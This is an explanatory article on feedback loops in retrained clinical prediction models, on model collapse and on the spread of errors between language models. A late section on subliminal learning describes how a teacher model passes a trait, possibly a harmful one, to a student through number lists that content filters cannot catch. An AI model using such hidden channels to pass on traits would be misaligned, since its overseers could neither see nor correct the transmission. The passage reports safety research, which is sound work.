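The model is the same in all three columns. It seems better in use by every measure of accuracy, although more patients have died. The silent trial measures the false positive rate correctly, but it cannot reveal the loop, because doctors cannot act on predictions they never see.

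Routine maintenance can make the problem worse. The model outputs a risk between 0 and 1, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which it counts the output as a predicted death. In the 2020 study, Adam and colleagues reset this threshold after every update to keep the false positive rate in the data fixed. In the example with p = 1, all 8,100 recorded survivors are below the threshold. To return to a false positive rate of 10%, the hospital has to lower the threshold until 810 of them are above it. If next year's patients are similar, the model will then wrongly predict death for 19% of those who could survive, and for 27% after another year and another reset.

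The area under the curve (AUC), the most common measure of accuracy, does not detect this. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen survivor. Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, moving the threshold does not change it. In one simulation, Adam and colleagues started with a model whose false positive rate was 20% and tested each updated version on uncorrupted records. The AUC stayed stable while the false positive rate kept rising.

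The AUC can rise because a model is harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It reserves the treatment for those with the longest expected survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

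Suppose the two groups are equally large and 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, with or without treatment. In the other group, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. The AUC is 0.60 when the hospital treats everyone and rises to 0.71 after the hospital follows the model, because the difference in survival between the groups is larger.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, which is the match between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed no outcomes and was therefore useless for treatment decisions. Their proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody.

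### What makes the loop stronger

The 2022 study used about 31,000 samples from MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Adam and colleagues trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours. For each following year up to 2019, they altered the labels according to the rule, retrained the models and tested them on the next year's patients.

The study retrained each model from scratch, so the declines in AUC cannot come from new training overwriting old weights. It shows these declines in graphs without exact figures, but the comparisons are clear.

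Developers often choose the alarm threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of alarms that are correct against the share of deaths the model catches. On MIMIC-IV, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. Adam and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold with a rate of 0.09. It initially had a lower F1 score but corrupted fewer than half as many records, and from about 2002, models using it had a better AUC on average. They write that a well-chosen threshold can more than halve error amplification while making the model only slightly less useful.

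Lowering p helped more than lowering the false positive rate by the same factor. A model with a false positive rate of 0.2 and p = 0.5 corrupts about as many records at the first update as one with a rate of 0.1 and p = 1, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. About half of the patients who set off a false alarm survive when p = 0.5, and their records contradict the corrupted ones, whereas all such patients die when p = 1, so no new record of a similar patient shows that the model was wrong.

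Model size mattered when there were many errors. At a false positive rate of 0.1, Adam and colleagues saw no clear difference between networks with zero to four hidden layers (the layers between input and output). At 0.2, the network with no hidden layers started out best and declined far less than the deeper ones. When the researchers switched the loop off, the deepest network did better than the simplest once enough data had accumulated. Its greater capacity helped it learn from correct records but also let it fit the corrupted ones more closely.

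In experiments with MIMIC-IV and a data set on incomes, Adam and colleagues found that updating more often made the decline significantly worse when they discarded older records, but made no significant difference when they kept all the data. Suppose the hospital in the example begins with 10,000 correct records and adds 10,000 a year, of which 900 are corrupted. If it keeps everything, the corrupted share is 4.5% after one year and 6% after two, and it approaches 9% as long as the false positive rate stays the same. If it trains only on the latest year, the share is already 9% after the first year.

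The 2020 study had found the same weakness in models that took one step of gradient descent on the newest records alone. Full retraining on only the past year's records was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital data. Records from before deployment protect the model here, just as replay protects against forgetting.

Adam and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees and are not neural networks, in the comparison that favoured leaving the model alone. Without the loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never changed, but with the loop it did worse.

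### Remedies for corrupted records

The loop may be detectable because the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted tends to jump after deployment, from 70% to 84% in the example. Adam and colleagues tested for such a jump and could detect the loop after 20 to 440 new records, depending on the model. The false positive rate of one model, trained on only 100 records, had risen from 0.2 to 0.456 by the time the test detected the loop. A real improvement in the model could also set off the test, so a hospital would need to investigate the cause.

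The most effective remedy in both studies was to exclude from each update every patient the model had predicted would die. This works because all the corrupted records are in that group, but it also discards good records. In the example with p = 1, the hospital would discard 1,600 records to remove 900 corrupted ones, and the only new deaths left to learn from would be the 300 the model had missed. Adam and colleagues note that this method improved the AUC on MIMIC-IV even without a loop, so part of its success may be specific to that data.

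Finding individual corrupted records was much harder. Adam and colleagues tested three methods on income and credit risk data. On the credit data, none of them did better than chance at finding the errors caused by the loop. Like the errors from faulty maintenance rules for machines, these errors affect many similar cases together, but they also agree with what the model already predicts.

Other methods limit what the model learns from the suspect records. One gives more weight to training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those from a trusted set of records. It reduced error amplification on MIMIC-IV, but without a loop it made the model slower to learn from new data. A cheaper method adjusts the predicted risk f during training, using the known false positive rate γ:

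adjusted risk = (1 − γ)f + γ

If γ is 0.2, a predicted risk of 0.5 counts as 0.6. A recorded death then produces a smaller loss, so training raises the predicted risk less. Two standard ways to prevent a network from fitting its data too closely also helped substantially: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Adam and colleagues suggest that elastic weight consolidation could also slow the loop, though they did not test this. The method would protect what the model learned from records it had not yet altered.

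Doctors can also weaken the loop by trusting the model less. In the 2020 study, the false positive rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Letting trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose worked for one type of model but not for random forests. Asking doctors afterwards whether a prediction was right is unreliable, because the prediction may have influenced their opinion. Adam and colleagues therefore propose recording doctors' opinions before and after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients.

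*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends changing what hospitals measure and predict. In a cluster-randomised trial, some hospitals or wards use the model and others do not. In the example, comparing 1,900 deaths with 1,000 would reveal a harm that the accuracy figures do not show. But such trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

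Developers can also train the model to predict a patient's outcome separately for each possible treatment, to separate the effect of withdrawing care from the effect of the illness. The training data would ideally come from randomised trials. If developers use ordinary records instead, they have to assume they have accounted for every important reason why doctors treated some patients differently from others.

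### When correct predictions spoil the data

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, argue that earlier work on models retrained on records they had altered unrealistically assumed that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. They simulated cases in which a model correctly warns of danger and doctors prevent the harm, so the record shows that a patient with high-risk measurements survived. Balcarcel and colleagues describe such a model as a victim of its own success.

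Suppose that half of the patients with a certain pattern of test results die without extra care, that extra care lowers their death rate to 30%, and that doctors provide it when the predicted risk is above 40%. A model trained on the old records predicts a risk of 50%, so these patients receive extra care. If developers then retrain the model only on the new records, it predicts 30%. Later patients with the same pattern don't receive extra care, and half of them die. The next retraining raises the prediction to 50% again, and the cycle repeats.

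The study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, used about 130,000 admissions at the Mount Sinai health system in New York and the Beth Israel Deaconess health system in Boston. Vaid and colleagues varied the share of correct alarms that led doctors to prevent the predicted harm. They set every model's threshold to catch 90% of cases, then measured how many false alarms resulted.

In the first scenario, the researchers retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care. In the second, doctors used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. The researchers then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death. The table shows the false positive rates.

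| Share of correct alarms that prevented harm | 0% | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, average over all updates | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| New model trained after the kidney model | 37% | 42% | 46% |

At the 5% level, the retrained model's false positive rate rose from 56% to 73% after a single update, and its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three updates. In the second scenario, 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data were linked to kidney injury. Preventing the injury changed 18 of these deaths to survivals at the 5% level and 185 at the 50% level. The problem also affected the new model, although it had never been in use.

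The published study reports these losses as drops in specificity (one minus the false positive rate). According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining in the first scenario and by 8% to 15% in the second.

Some of the decline may come from neglect rather than prevented deaths. In the main results, 1% of the patients who would have survived, as the model predicted, instead received less attention and died. At the invented hospital with 1,000 expected deaths, the settings for the first update would give about 45 prevented deaths at the 5% level and about 40 deaths from neglect. Those 40 patients had looked low-risk, so a retrained model that must catch 90% of deaths may have to flag many more patients who resemble them.

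This could explain why the average false positive rate rose more between 0% and 5% than between 5% and 50%, if the 0% case included no neglect. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining can damage a model even without neglect, but the figures above do not separate the two effects.

In the third scenario, doctors used the kidney model and the death model at the same time. The researchers assumed that acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and made any earlier prediction from the other model invalid. Acting on 10% of correct alarms invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 death predictions out of 23,053. Acting on 75% invalidated 5,841 kidney predictions and 6,962 death predictions. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for the kidney model and from 49% to 35% for the death model.

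These losses result largely from the assumption, since an invalidated prediction counted as a failure even if it came true. No retraining took place, so the losses also have a different cause from those in the other scenarios. Predicting again after each change in treatment would address the problem, but it requires new measurements.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies for the first two scenarios. One removed patients from the data if doctors had acted on a prediction about them, and the other added an input that marked those patients. Neither fully corrected the rise in false alarms in the first scenario. In the second, both helped to varying degrees when doctors prevented few cases, but made no noticeable difference when doctors prevented many.

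Both remedies require knowing which predictions doctors acted on. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients affected. Without tracking, developers might have to exclude everyone the model had flagged, as Adam and colleagues did.

### Performative prediction

Researchers call it performative prediction when using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. This includes both false alarms that come true and correct alarms that prevent harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term outcome feedback loop for cases where a decision based on a model affects the outcome, and later training includes that outcome.

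*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes two goals for such a model. A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible loss on the data its own use produces. Neither goal guarantees good outcomes for patients, as a simple case shows. Suppose a model assigns the same risk of death, θ, to every patient in a group, and higher predictions lead doctors to give less care:

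share who die = 0.1 + 0.5θ

If the model first predicts a 10% risk of death, 15% of patients die. After retraining it predicts 15%, and 17.5% die. Each retraining halves the distance to 20%, where the prediction matches the death rate and the model stops changing. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but half of the deaths result from its use.

With squared error as the loss, the optimal model in this case predicts a risk of zero. Its loss is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model, and only 10% of patients die. But if the 0.5 in the formula were 0.9, the optimal model would predict certain death. Every patient would then die, and the loss would be zero.

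Retraining does not always converge. In the example of patients who alternate between receiving and losing extra care, no prediction is stable. Standard proofs of convergence require the data to respond only weakly to changes in the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that fresh or accumulated real data can also stabilize these loops, including when language models train on generated text. Consistent with this, the loop in an experiment by Adam and colleagues on simple artificial data reduced accuracy at first, but the models recovered as more correct records accumulated.

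### Evidence from deployed models

The studies by Adam, Vaid and their colleagues are all simulations based on past records. They show what would happen under given assumptions about doctors, but not how often doctors in a real hospital follow a wrong prediction or how many patients die as a result. Balcarcel and colleagues also argue from hypothetical cases. In one, a model gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, which is too low for them to qualify for a form of life support. After such patients have gone without it for some years, the retrained model puts their chance at 0%.

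Treatment can distort medical records even when no model is involved. In a 2015 study of pneumonia, a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Asthma raises the risk, but these patients had received more intensive care. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes a similar possibility, in which a doctor recognises a high-risk patient and prevents kidney injury by giving extra fluids. The study assumes that such cases are too rare to matter, but acknowledges that testing the model on other patients' records could not show whether this is true.

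Some health services have retrained models in conditions where the loop could occur. Scotland has used a score called SPARRA since 2006 to predict emergency hospital admissions. General practitioners can see their patients' scores and offer extra care to those at high risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was already in use. If a high score had led a doctor to prevent an admission, version 4 would have learned from the record of a high-risk patient who stayed out of hospital.

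Version 4 predicted admissions slightly better than version 3 (AUC 0.799 versus 0.781). The same loop could have affected this comparison, because every admission that version 3 helped prevent would count as one of its errors. The results do not show whether this happened often enough to matter.

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Bridging the gap* reports that the model performed much worse in new hospitals than during development, and that its developers responded by retraining it on updated records. The review attributes the drop to differences in patients, working practices and record-keeping. It does not examine whether earlier alerts had altered the records used for retraining.

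The clearest evidence from a deployed system comes from outside medicine. A 2020 analysis by Malik, which Adam and colleagues cite, found that house-price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified pricing errors, and that overestimates in particular pushed prices up. The equivalent effect would be harder to measure in a hospital. Vaid and colleagues warn that a model's true effect on care may be unmeasurable unless someone records which predictions doctors acted on, and that the altered data stays in patients' records permanently.

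## Errors passed from one model to the next

Errors can spread between models that share no weights, through the text they learn from. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found that models from two companies completed scientific text with the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Models trained mainly on the output of earlier models also lose rare cases, a decline that researchers call model collapse. Keeping the original data limits this decline, but it also keeps any errors in that data. A model can also pass on a preference to another model through lists of numbers that contain no visible sign of it.

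### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. The first happened when someone digitised two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The second was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the wrong phrase in English in 2017 and 2019.

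By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in 2022 and that the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found more examples. Magazinov suggested that a language model had picked up the phrase from a badly scanned paper, and that fraudulent authors had copied the model's output. This cannot explain the two earliest Iranian papers, which came before GPT-3.

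Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on what is known about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, the collection of web pages that also supplied part of the Pile. The models reproduced the phrase in its original context, so the test does not establish how often they would use it in new writing or whether they wrote any of the 22 papers.

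GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and there seems to be no published test of later models. The later models' training data may well include articles explaining the mistake. A model could learn from these articles that the phrase is wrong, but they also repeat it.

Correcting one model would not solve the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models separately, so each model probably learned the phrase from overlapping web text, and a new model could learn it too. The shared text is hard to correct because Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes and many developers do not disclose which parts they use. A filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the error, and it would miss similar errors that nobody has noticed.

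Publishers have not treated the phrase consistently either. Springer Nature retracted one paper that contained it, citing several problems, and MDPI corrected the phrase in another to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", according to Retraction Watch, but later issued a correction.

### Model collapse

The nonsense phrase persists because models and authors repeat it. Correct but rare information can disappear because models do not repeat it often enough. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights:

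1. They fine-tuned the model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.
2. They showed it each block of 64 tokens from that text and had it write the next 64.
3. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, then used that model to write new ones.

They repeated the last two steps over several generations and ran the whole experiment five times. In one version, they trained later models only on generated text. In another, they added back a random 10% of the original text in each generation.

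Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning it predicted the text much better. Later generations did worse. In an earlier version of the study, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text, they saw a drop in performance that they describe as minor.

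A larger share of the text generated by later models consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, so the text became less varied. Later models also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

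The way the models generated text may have contributed to the loss of variety. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) points out that the experiment used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. But rare cases can disappear even when a model samples without this bias.

### A distribution estimated from its own samples

*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of someone who rolls a fair die ten times, never gets a 2, and then reweights the die to match the results. The new die can never roll a 2. In ten rolls of a fair die, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the six numbers will be missing.

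Rare cases are the most likely to disappear. Suppose 100 sentences describe the symptoms of a disease. Ninety mention a common symptom, nine mention a less common one, and one mentions a rare one. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new sentences by drawing symptoms at random. Each later model does the same, learning only from the previous model's sentences. The table shows the chance that each symptom has disappeared.

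| Original share | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| 9% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 20% |

The common symptom is almost certain to survive all ten rounds. The rare one has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of disappearing in the first round, and once its share reaches zero, it can never return. Averaging over many repetitions of the experiment can hide this loss, because the rare symptom becomes more common in the few repetitions that keep it, so its average share would still be 1%.

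Every model in this example learns its training data perfectly, so the loss comes only from sampling. Shumailov and colleagues note that errors can also arise when a model is unable to represent the data or when training fails to find the best weights. They prove that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of its own samples eventually shrinks its spread to zero.

Larger samples slow the loss of rare symptoms. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, a symptom with a 1% share would almost never disappear in one round, but one with a 0.01% share would still have a 37% chance of disappearing. Fresh data can bring a lost symptom back. If ten of the 100 sentences in each round came from the original distribution, a lost symptom with an original share of 1% would have about a 10% chance of reappearing in any round.

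The rare symptom disappears because it is missing from the training data. This would happen even if each model started from new random weights, with no old knowledge to overwrite, so it is not catastrophic forgetting, although the result can look similar.

### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of models. In the first, each model's output replaced all the earlier data. In the second, each model's output was added to the original data and the output of every earlier model.

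Researchers trained small language models, with nine million to 125 million weights, on short children's stories. Each model started from new weights. When generated stories replaced the old ones, the loss on stories like the originals rose with each generation. When generated stories were added to the old ones instead, the loss stayed the same or fell. Adding stories also gave each model more training data, so the researchers also trained models on generated data sets that grew at the same rate but left out the original stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly than when generated stories replaced the old ones without the data set growing.

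In a simple linear model, each round of sampling adds error. If new data replaces the old, each round adds its full error. If data accumulates, the new samples in round n make up 1/n of the total, so they shift the model 1/n as far and add 1/n² as much squared error. The table gives the total squared error after 100 rounds as a multiple of the first round's.

| Training data | Sum | Total after 100 rounds |
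|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 5.2 |
| Original data and all outputs | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | at most 1.6 |

The first two sums grow without limit, while the third never exceeds 1.65. In the third case, original data makes up a shrinking share of the total, but the error stays bounded.

Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly from one generation to the next in a test with pictures of faces. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

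GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories in the language test, so the test shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. As with replay, keeping old data also keeps its errors, such as the bad scans that produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

### The dispute in 2026

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, an error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

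Schaeffer, who worked on both papers, and his colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all existing data after training each model. Even in a simple model where generated data replaces everything, the time until only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. They estimate that, with as much text as exists online, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But they expect some rare cases to be lost much sooner, and say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

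Other researchers are less optimistic about mixing real and generated data. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimate the maximum amount of generated data a model can train on and still avoid collapse in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. This can be compatible with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since a model's error could stay bounded but stop falling as the developer adds data.

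The amount of fresh data also matters. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), an image-generation method drifted from the true distribution when only 10% of the data in each round was fresh. But *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) argues that repeated estimates of a bell curve need not collapse even if the share of real data approaches zero. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the results of earlier experiments with mixed data had ranged from serious damage to no collapse.

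Even a stable count of rare cases can hide the loss of typical examples. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained a series of models on small sets of clothing pictures that mixed real and generated images. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had deliberately added random changes to some generated images, which pushed other items into the bag category and made real bags less typical.

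By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that repeatedly replacing real data with generated data damages models, and there was good evidence that keeping the original data limits the average error. The main open question was how much rare information would be lost from realistic mixtures of real and generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still describes collapse as generally irreversible. That is true of a model with no access to the lost information, but a developer who has kept the original data can train a new model.

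### Subliminal learning

Generated data can also change a model in ways that have nothing to do with its apparent content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model could acquire a trait from a teacher model's unrelated output, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
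2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes became more likely to answer "cat", although nothing in the lists referred to an animal. A harmful trait could be passed on in the same way, and a filter for false or offensive statements would find nothing to remove.

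Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation that depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The two-weight model illustrates it. Suppose both start at (1, 0), and the teacher then acquires a trait that moves its weights to (1, 0.5). Its answer to a question about the trait, represented by the input (0, 1), rises from 0 to 0.5. The student trains only on an unrelated input, B = (0.6, 0.8), for which the teacher's answer is 1.0 and the student's is 0.6. Training the student to match the teacher's answer moves its weights to (1.24, 0.32), which also raises its answer about the trait from 0 to 0.32.

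In general, if the student and teacher started from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small step towards the teacher's answers cannot move the student away from the direction in which the teacher changed. This guarantee may not hold if they started from different weights, because the effect of each weight in a large network depends on the others. In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different starting weights.

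Later research challenged this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it. "Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the collection of text for OLMo.

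| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights, not data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

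In every row, transfer occurred more often than chance would explain. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. The preference also passed between models of different sizes and designs. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

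The preference may pass partly through how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with lists of random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

It is less clear how easily subliminal learning happens in ordinary use. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, whereas Tang and colleagues still found it in Pythia. The studies used different models, so both results could be right, but subliminal learning cannot always require LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the wording around a question. When training and testing used the same standard instruction, one version of Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with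 8.9% before training. It mentioned them in 12.9% when the test left out that instruction.

Tang and colleagues also tested training in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Here the signal was partly visible, because the teacher's probabilities covered animal names even when the text contained none. In a related test, removing those names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

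Most of these experiments study harmless preferences passed once from teacher to student. Xie and Hu point out that it is not yet known whether such traits persist when each student teaches the next.

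## Updating a clinical model or leaving it locked

A hospital can avoid the risks of retraining by keeping its model locked, but the model then becomes outdated as patients, tests and treatments change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with records from seven Toronto hospitals, in which updating a model when its patients changed worked better during the COVID-19 pandemic than leaving it locked. But an update can harm some patients while average accuracy improves. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) describes adding laboratory results to a model that lists emergency patients likely to need a hospital bed. The new list caught more of these patients overall, but only 4.2% of those without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. Current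 US guidance and a coming EU duty address updates, but a model could satisfy either and still harm patients in this way.

### Detecting a shift without knowing the outcomes

A data shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. It can arise over time or when a model is used at another hospital. Subasri and colleagues studied such shifts in the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards between 2010 and 2020. Their model was a neural network with 91 inputs, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports. Every 24 hours, it predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers trained it on records up to 2018 and tested it on records from 2019 and 2020.

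A hospital that waits for accuracy to fall before it updates a model may react too late, because it takes time to learn which patients died. The researchers therefore looked for shifts without using outcomes:

1. They ran the model on a sample of earlier patients and a sample of recent ones, and recorded the predicted risks.
2. They measured the difference between the two sets of predictions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
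3. If the difference was larger than chance would readily explain, they counted it as a shift.

The MMD compares how similar predictions are within each sample and between the samples:

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of predictions within each of two patient samples with the average similarity between the samples. Two predictions are similar if they are close together. When both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages differ only by chance, and the MMD is close to zero. If recent patients have higher predicted risks than earlier ones, the similarity between the samples falls and the MMD rises.

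This method detected a shift when a model trained in community hospitals was applied to patients from academic hospitals, but not the reverse. It also detected shifts at one hospital when the number of orders for two blood tests changed. Those shifts coincided with a drop of 0.12 in the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases. The method detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It also detected none over the pandemic as a whole, but checking 14 days at a time revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

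The method can miss a shift because it uses only the model's predictions, which depend on the patients' measurements. Suppose a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose measurements are the same as before. The predictions stay the same, so the method finds no shift, although the model is now wrong. The method could miss error amplification for the same reason.

### Updated and locked models during the pandemic

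Subasri and colleagues simulated daily use of the model from March 2019 to August 2020. They kept one copy locked and trained another on recent records when they detected a shift. Updating this way worked better than updating at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than not updating. With the best settings, they tested 1,000 hospital stays for a shift and trained on 60 days of data. They appear to have chosen these settings using the same months in which they compared the models, which would favour updating.

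The study's reported gain supports the claim that updating helped, but not any claim about how much. The study reports a "Delta AUROC" of 0.44, meaning the AUC of the updated model minus that of the locked one. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Yet the study gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model in five groups of diagnoses, using test data that included the pandemic. The 0.44 may be a misprint or use a different unit, but the study does not explain it.

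The researchers also report that longer training periods led to "catastrophic forgetting and overfitting". They probably mean more passes through the recent data, since the number of passes was one of the settings they varied. The study does not separate forgetting from overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of its training data and does worse on new patients. In a test across hospitals, fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals steadily worsened the model's performance at academic ones, which is clearer evidence of forgetting.

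The simulation could not show whether an updated model would spoil its own training data, because no doctor acted on its predictions.

### Old records, new records or both

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four policies using data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The researchers used logistic regression, a simple model with one weight for each input, to predict whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. They defined an episode as at least three hours above 250 milligrams per decilitre. They divided the patients into six batches by date and, under three of the policies, retrained the model as each new batch arrived.

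The table shows the average AUC and the gap, in percentage points, between the detection rates for two groups of patients. The detection rate is the share of truly high-risk weeks that the model flags. Education and income are those of the patient's caregivers.

| Training data | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only (locked) | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
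| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of all past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The mixture of periods in the random sample helped most, much as replay helps a network that learns in stages. The sample was about as large as a single batch, so the extra accuracy did not come from having more data. It did not come from recency either, because updating on the latest batch alone was hardly better than not updating.

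In the averages reported by Bilionis and colleagues, the locked model had the widest gap by sex and by education, and training on the latest batch alone gave the narrowest gap by sex. These averages do not support their claim that training on the latest batch alone consistently widened the gaps between groups.

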